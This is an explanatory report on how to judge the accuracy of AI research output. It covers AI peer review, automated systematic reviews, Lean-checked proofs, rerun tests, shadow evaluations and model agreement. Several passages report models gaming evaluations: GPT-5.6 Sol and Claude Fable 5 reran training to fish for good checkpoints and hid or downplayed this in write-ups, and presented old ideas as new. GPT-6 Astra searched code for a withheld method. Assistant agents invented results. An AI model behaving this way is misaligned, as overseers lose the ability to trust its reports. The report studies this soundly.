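In this study, scoring the AI reviews by how well they matched the human ones would have counted about 26% of the models' criticisms as errors, because they matched nothing a referee had written. The scientists judged 82% of those unmatched criticisms correct, almost the same share as among the matched ones (84%). The referees would also have scored poorly on such a test, since a second referee raised only about 26% of the points that the first one did.

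### Automated systematic reviews

A systematic review is the most formal kind of synthesis. A team fixes its question and rules in advance, screens every study a search returns, extracts data from those that qualify, assesses their quality and combines the results. The published review is an obvious reference for a model attempting the same task. But *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) cites evidence that about 15% of the data items people extract for these reviews contain errors, most of them minor, such as faulty rounding.

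In *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, first posted in 2025, Christian Cao of the University of Toronto and colleagues tested otto-SR, a system that uses language models for several of these steps. They compared it with graduate-level researchers on two of them.

| Step | Material | otto-SR | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening: eligible articles kept | 32,357 articles from 5 reviews | 96.7% | 81.7% |
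| Screening: ineligible articles rejected | the same articles | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Extracting data: items correct | 4,495 items from 7 reviews | 93.1% | 79.7% |

At these rates, if 100 of 10,000 articles were eligible, otto-SR would keep 97 of them and the researchers 82. Each would also keep about 200 ineligible articles.

The two steps used references of different quality. Screening was scored against the original review team's decisions, so including a study that the team had wrongly excluded would count as an error. For data extraction, people who did not know the source of each answer first determined the correct value. The second method is fairer but takes more work.

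Cao and colleagues then had otto-SR reproduce and update 12 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation known for its strict methods. Two people checked every discrepancy. Otto-SR found 114 eligible studies, while the original authors had found 64. If the original lists had served as the answer key, at least 50 of otto-SR's correct inclusions would have been marked as mistakes, and its precision would have been at most 56%. Some of the extra studies may have come out after the original searches, so they may not all be oversights by the original authors.

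With the added studies and the human checks, the main result became statistically significant in two reviews and stopped being significant in one. A small change in an estimate near the threshold is enough to cause this. Hamilton, McKenzie and colleagues, in *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses*, had experienced people repeat parts of ten published reviews. They often got inconsistent results from the same steps, but this seldom changed the combined estimates meaningfully. A reference can therefore be wrong in many details and still reach a sound conclusion, which is a reason to score the details and the conclusion separately.

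### Objections to the otto-SR result

Justin Clark of Bond University objected in *Nature*'s *AI Slashes Time to Produce Gold-Standard Medical Reviews* (2025) that otto-SR "only does two of the big tasks of a review". It did not design the review, search for studies, assess their risk of bias, analyse the data or write up the results. A later version of the paper adds risk-of-bias assessment, where otto-SR's judgements agreed closely with the reference on two scales (0.98 and 0.95 out of 1) and less closely on a third (0.74). The rest of Clark's objection still limits what people can conclude about whole reviews, but it does not weaken the figures for screening and extraction.

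A more serious problem is that outsiders can't check those figures. According to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, which a University of British Columbia librarian maintains, the tool had not been released publicly as of 2026. Results for similar tools also vary widely with the material. In *Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3*, accuracy was 72.6% and 75.3% on two datasets and 96.3% on a third, so the 93.1% on otto-SR's seven reviews may not hold for others.

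Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, examined 229 studies of this kind, covering 440 tests. In 65% of the tests, the researchers claimed that the model did better than the comparison. In 99.8%, they did not report setting aside the test material before adjusting the model's instructions. Without that step, researchers can keep changing the instructions until the model does well on the articles they will test it on. Cao co-wrote this critique. Missing information does not prove that a test was faulty, and Lai and colleagues rated about 61% of the assessments as having a low risk of bias, but the field's many reports of superiority deserve some suspicion.

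Part of the models' apparent error rate also comes from the references. *Analysis of article screening and data extraction performance* compared a system called ISLaR with expert reviewers on studies of pneumococcal vaccination. For 61% of the items that ISLaR extracted wrongly, the human reviewers had disagreed with each other. Some of those items were probably hard to read, but for others the reference may have been wrong.

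Evidence from everyday use is less favourable than test results. In *Nature*'s *Why AI can't be trusted to write scientific reviews*, Cochrane's editor-in-chief reports that reviews take longer with the tools the organisation has tried than by hand. In *Closing the screening gap but not the writing gap*, language models screened articles well for two reviews on liver disease but wrote poor manuscripts. Cochrane has designed a trial called CESAR to get better evidence. It will compare several tools with one shared control group and add or drop tools as results come in, so that tools don't become obsolete before their evaluation ends.

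### Design choices that can change the winner

| Study | Who wrote the human text | What the graders judged | Did omissions count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skarlinski and colleagues | Wikipedia volunteers | single statements | no |
| Asai and colleagues | PhD students and postdocs, in about an hour | whole answers | indirectly |
| Lozano and colleagues | specialists, in 200–300 words | whole summaries | yes |
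| Kim, Yoon and colleagues | journal referees | single criticisms and whole reviews | in a separate analysis |

The models did best against Wikipedia's volunteers and researchers who had only an hour, and worst against senior specialists writing on their own subject. The four studies differ in too many other ways to prove that the writer's skill is the cause, but it is the obvious explanation. "Better than a human" means little unless the study also reports who the human was and how long they had. For someone deciding whether to trust a model's report on brenolide, the useful comparison is with the text they would otherwise read, which may be a hurried summary by a junior colleague.

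Judging single statements ignores omissions, while judging whole texts rewards coverage and good organisation but misses errors. Kim, Yoon and colleagues used both methods and got a different winner from each. A study can combine them by grading a sample of statements from each text, then counting how many of the points a specialist expects in any good answer appear in each. The specialist should list these points before seeing either text, or the list will tend to follow whichever text they read first.

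Blinding often fails in ways that are easy to overlook. The headache specialists could often tell which summary a colleague had written. In the peer-review study, each AI criticism was a claim followed by quoted evidence, a layout that referees seldom use. The final questionnaire also asked the scientists to compare the AI reviewers with the human ones. Shuffling single statements, as in the WikiCrow study, hides authorship better. For whole texts, researchers can at least use the same layout and citation style for both, then ask the graders to guess who wrote each one, so that readers know how well the blinding worked.

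The models in all these studies are at least a generation old. WikiCrow and OpenScholar date from 2024, and even GPT-5.2 is well behind the current models. Newer models may close the gap in the headache study. Human writers improve more slowly than models, so findings that favour people will probably go out of date sooner than those that favour models.

All of these results depend on graders noticing errors, and the *DeepFact* experts, working alone, missed many of the errors planted in reports from their own fields. If graders miss errors equally often in both texts, the gap between the texts looks smaller than it is, but the better text still scores higher. The comparison can mislead when one writer's errors are harder to see. If a specialist's summary contains 10 errors and a model's contains 14, graders might catch 70% of the specialist's errors but only 50% of the model's, because the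 model's are in smooth, confident sentences. They would then count 7 in each and call the two summaries equally accurate. The headache specialists' 43 flaws against 44 could reflect this problem or a true tie, and the study provides no way to tell which.

WikiCrow's lead is harder to attribute to errors that the graders missed. To eliminate the lead, the graders would have had to catch unsupported statements in WikiCrow's articles only about half as often as in Wikipedia's, without knowing which articles the statements came from. A future study could test this by planting errors in both kinds of article and comparing how many the graders find in each. With 50 planted errors in each kind, each detection rate would have a margin of error of up to 14 points, small enough to reveal a difference that could eliminate WikiCrow's lead.

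## Choosing a standard when no person can judge the claim directly

Specialists can compare two reviews of brenolide because they can read the studies being reviewed. Suppose instead that a model analyses hospital records itself and reports that brenolide works only in patients with a certain gene variant. No cardiologist knows whether that is true, and none could find out by reading more papers.

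A literature search will probably find nothing, because nobody has studied the question. An annotator would then label the claim inconclusive, whether the model had made a discovery or a programming error. If the search does find a paper that disagrees, that paper may be wrong. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports a substantial problem with the published record on the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which supports one of the largest results in mathematics. An annotator who checked that report against the journals would have found the published proof and probably marked the report as contradicted.

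A literature search can still show that a finding is old or that it misdescribes earlier work. But a project needs evidence from outside the literature to learn whether a new finding is true.

| Standard | How it works | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | a program checks every step of a mathematical argument | whether the formal statement means what the claim says |
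| Rerun | another team repeats the analysis, ideally on other patients | whether the measurement fits the claim |
| Outcome | the model predicts a trial's result before the trial ends | whether the prediction was specific enough to fail |
| Withheld result | a team with an unpublished trial compares the finding with its own | whether a different answer could also be right |
| Agreement among models | several models analyse the records separately | whether they would all make the same mistake |

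### Proofs that a computer checks

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* (Bailey, 2026) reports that Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof was 129 pages long and took months to verify. His first version, from 1993, contained an error.

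In September 2026, an internal Anthropic model completed a proof of the theorem in Lean. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who had been formalising a different proof, describes its route in the Xena Project's *FLT* (2026). Anthropic asked him to look at the 13 million lines of code. He had to compile the code without needing to follow every line, but his own computer ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the work until he had seen it compile. The company then lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled.

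Axiom, a mathematics company, did the same for the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, and the result has 43.1 million lines. Reading it at one line a second, eight hours every day, would take a person about four years.

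*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record, along with many typos and missing conditions. The formalization had to depart from the published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, points out that the theorem is true but its published proof was wrong. An annotator would therefore label "the theorem is true" as supported and "the published argument proves it" as contradicted.

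### Does the formal statement say the same thing?

People need to read the statement being proved, even though they do not need to follow the proof. In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and compiles. It is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

Nobody could prove that version, so people would discover the mistake. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. If the code covered only exponents divisible by four, Lean would accept a correct proof of a result that Fermat himself could have proved. An annotator who saw only that the proof had compiled would mark the full theorem as supported.

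OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026. For around 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code (13%), the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper's main theorem is Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main results, so the mistake would be the reader's if they took "comes with Lean code" to apply to the whole paper.

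Reading the statement can also take a lot of work. Axiom's statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. In November 2026, Buzzard had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional groups on the list. He considers the proof itself the best evidence that the statement is right. If a faulty definition had left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and Axiom could not have proved it. A definition that let too many groups onto the list would be harder to notice, because it would make the theorem easier to prove.

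Google DeepMind likewise tells readers of *Formal Papers*, its collection of research papers that AI has translated into Lean, that people must still verify whether the formal statements match the originals. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large effort of this kind but warn that a careless one would be more likely to do lasting damage than merely waste resources.

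The method's main limit for factuality work is that it applies only to mathematics. Lean could check a statistical formula in the brenolide report, but not whether the drug works.

### Running the work again

For empirical claims, the nearest equivalent is to repeat the work and measure the result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such a test by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a better way of training a language model. Epoch then compared the gains with those from SDPO, a recent human-invented method that neither model had seen.

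Even a measured result depends on a person deciding what to compare. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also slowed training, and part of its gain came from outside the permitted work. After correcting for both, Epoch put the figure at 15%.

The models' write-ups would have given a reader a better impression. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a good score more likely to occur by chance. Suppose a useless method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of ten runs will then be about 1.5 points above the average, and a write-up that reports only that run will show a gain where there is none. In its working notes, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's write-up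 did not mention its own reruns.

A fresh set of runs, with the number fixed in advance, would expose that kind of inflation. Owen and Bye also found that both write-ups presented existing ideas as new. Finding this required comparing the methods with earlier work and reading the models' reasoning, because new runs would not reveal it.

In the brenolide example, rerunning the model's code on the same hospital records would show whether the reported numbers came from the data, but it would repeat any flaw in the records, such as doctors giving the drug to healthier patients. An analysis of another hospital's patients would be a stronger test, and a randomised trial would be stronger still.

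### Waiting for the outcome

When a model makes claims about which patients will benefit from a treatment, the project can test them by having the model predict the result of a trial that is still running. The project records the prediction, the date and the exact result that would count against it, then waits for the trial to finish, so nobody has to understand how the model reached its answer.

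A single correct prediction is weak evidence. On yes-or-no predictions with even odds, a model that guesses will get at least 8 out of 10 right about 5% of the time, so a project needs dozens of predictions before it can conclude much about a model's accuracy. A trial can also fail for reasons unrelated to the claim, such as too low a dose.

The greater difficulty is time, because clinical trials take years (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*). By the time a brenolide trial ended, the model that had predicted its result would be obsolete. The outcome would still settle the claim, but it would be little help in deciding whether to trust current models.

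### Asking someone who already knows the answer

A project can avoid the wait if somebody has done the research but not yet published it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, call this a shadow evaluation. They gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to Claude Opus 4.8, working as an agent with six days, $3,000 for the model's own use and separate credits for experiments. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built for. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

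| | Personas | Tables |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |
| Main complaint | results depended on choices made after the fact | a general conclusion from a few failed attempts |

On the second question, the agent tried several ways to detect unfamiliar data, failed, and argued that no such method could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap". A general reader might have accepted the conclusion, because the agent had run real experiments and reported them in detail. But Nguyen, who had spent months on the problem, could see how little the agent had tried.

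The authors were not neutral. They knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and some of the researchers who designed the study are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. Two papers are also a tiny sample. The authors disclosed these limitations and published the reviews. An AI reviewer, told to judge the finished papers as a conference referee would, had raised many of the same complaints, which makes it less likely that the authors rejected the papers out of bias.

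Ordinary peer review would have been less informative. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Developers can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. If each weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

Withheld results also stop working as a standard once models can learn them in training. The personas paper is now public, so future models may learn its findings. Epoch's test had the same problem within months. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, which had probably been in its training data, and it searched the code for the method's name. Kirgis's team plans to keep running shadow evaluations, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*,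 and will need new unpublished papers and willing authors each time.

### When the models agree

Asking several models is the cheapest option, but their agreement is easy to misread because they may share errors. Suppose five models each judge 100 claims as true or false, and each is right on 80. If their errors are independent, all five are very unlikely to make the same mistake. But if they learned from the same faulty review, for example, all five could give the same wrong answer on 15 claims, even if their few remaining errors are independent.

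| | Independent errors | 15 shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Each model's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 94% | 85% |
| Claims on which all five agree | 33 | 78 |
| Share of those claims that are wrong | 0.1% | 19% |

The models with shared errors agree more than twice as often as those without, yet almost one in five of their unanimous answers is wrong. A project therefore cannot tell from agreement alone whether its models share errors.

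Models from different companies sometimes fail in the same way. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 both inflated their results by repeating training runs. When Kirgis and colleagues gave Sol the question about tables, it made many of the same mistakes as Opus 4.8, including drawing conclusions from experiments that were too small. These few runs on research tasks do not show how strongly the models' errors would correlate on factual claims.

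A project can measure how often two models make the same errors by testing them on its own known-answer claims. If each model is wrong on 20% of the claims, independent errors would coincide on about 4%. If both are wrong on the same 15%, their agreement adds little. Here too, the set needs true claims as well as false ones. The AI reviewer in Kirgis and colleagues' study never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision, but both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record.

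### Four positions on human gold labels

None of these standards covers most of a research report, so someone still has to decide what counts as a gold label. That decision matters more when models score high, because flaws in the labels then affect the score as much as the model does. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) notes that about 6% of the labels in the validation set of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, are wrong or ambiguous.

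One option is to **keep experts as labellers but give them more time and pay**. Kirgis and colleagues come closest to arguing for this, since their method relies on graders who know the exact question and can spend days on a review. Huang and colleagues object that expertise is too scarce and fragmented for several experts to check every claim. At two hours per claim and the *DeepFact* rate of $30 an hour, checking 40 claims would take 80 hours and cost $2,400, which need not be prohibitive for an important report. But nobody has tested how much the extra time would improve on the 60.8% that the *DeepFact* experts achieved alone. Extra time would not help with the gene variant, because there is nothing for the expert to find.

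**Experts as auditors.** Huang and colleagues would have experts settle disputes between a model and the existing labels, as in Audit-then-Score. Amazon argues that one-time human answers will stop being good enough as AI approaches human expertise, so benchmarks will need continual revision. However, auditing disputes doesn't reveal errors that the model and the labels share. New findings are also hard to audit, since an auditor may have two well-written rationales and no evidence that decides between them. Huang and colleagues compare their procedure to science, where later findings overturn earlier conclusions. That works for a benchmark that will last for years, but it doesn't help someone who has to act on the brenolide report this month.

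A model can label the claims while people spot-check its labels. Jain and colleagues' experiments support a version of this in which the model labels the claims it is confident about and people label the rest. Huang and colleagues also plan to hand most of their auditing to models. But spot checks depend on people noticing the model's errors. If 10% of a model's labels are wrong and the checkers notice 55% of the mistakes, they will report an error rate of 5.5%. A project can correct for this by testing the checkers on claims with known answers, as long as those claims resemble the real ones.

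Models can also check one another's work to some extent. In the logs from their study, Kirgis and colleagues found five cases where assistant agents invented or misreported results. The agent in charge caught all five because it was instructed to double-check, but there may be other cases that both it and the researchers missed.

One standard is to accept **only outside tests**. Buzzard took this position on a single proof when he refused to make claims about Anthropic's code before it compiled. As a general rule, it would leave most of a research report without gold labels, including any judgement about what twenty trials show together. It would also favour the tasks that models do best, because developers can train models by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check. Such training is much harder when success is vague or slow to appear. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing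 chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

Evidence from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, supports the same conclusion. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model's record on mathematics or code is therefore a poor guide to whether it can weigh conflicting trials.

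Epoch AI grades models on open-ended tasks from its own staff's work, such as planning research projects, and holds them to the standard it expects of people. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models averaged 65%. These grades are useful, but they again depend on a human judge, whom the outside test was supposed to replace.

For new findings, supporters of outside tests are right to prefer "inconclusive" to a gold label nobody can justify. The gene-variant claim should stay inconclusive until another team has tested it on other patients, however many experts or models find it plausible. The testers also need to be free to publish what they find. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post about GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. For claims about what published studies show, waiting for an outside test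 would ignore evidence that people can read now, and experts who audit disputes have the best measured record of judging that evidence.
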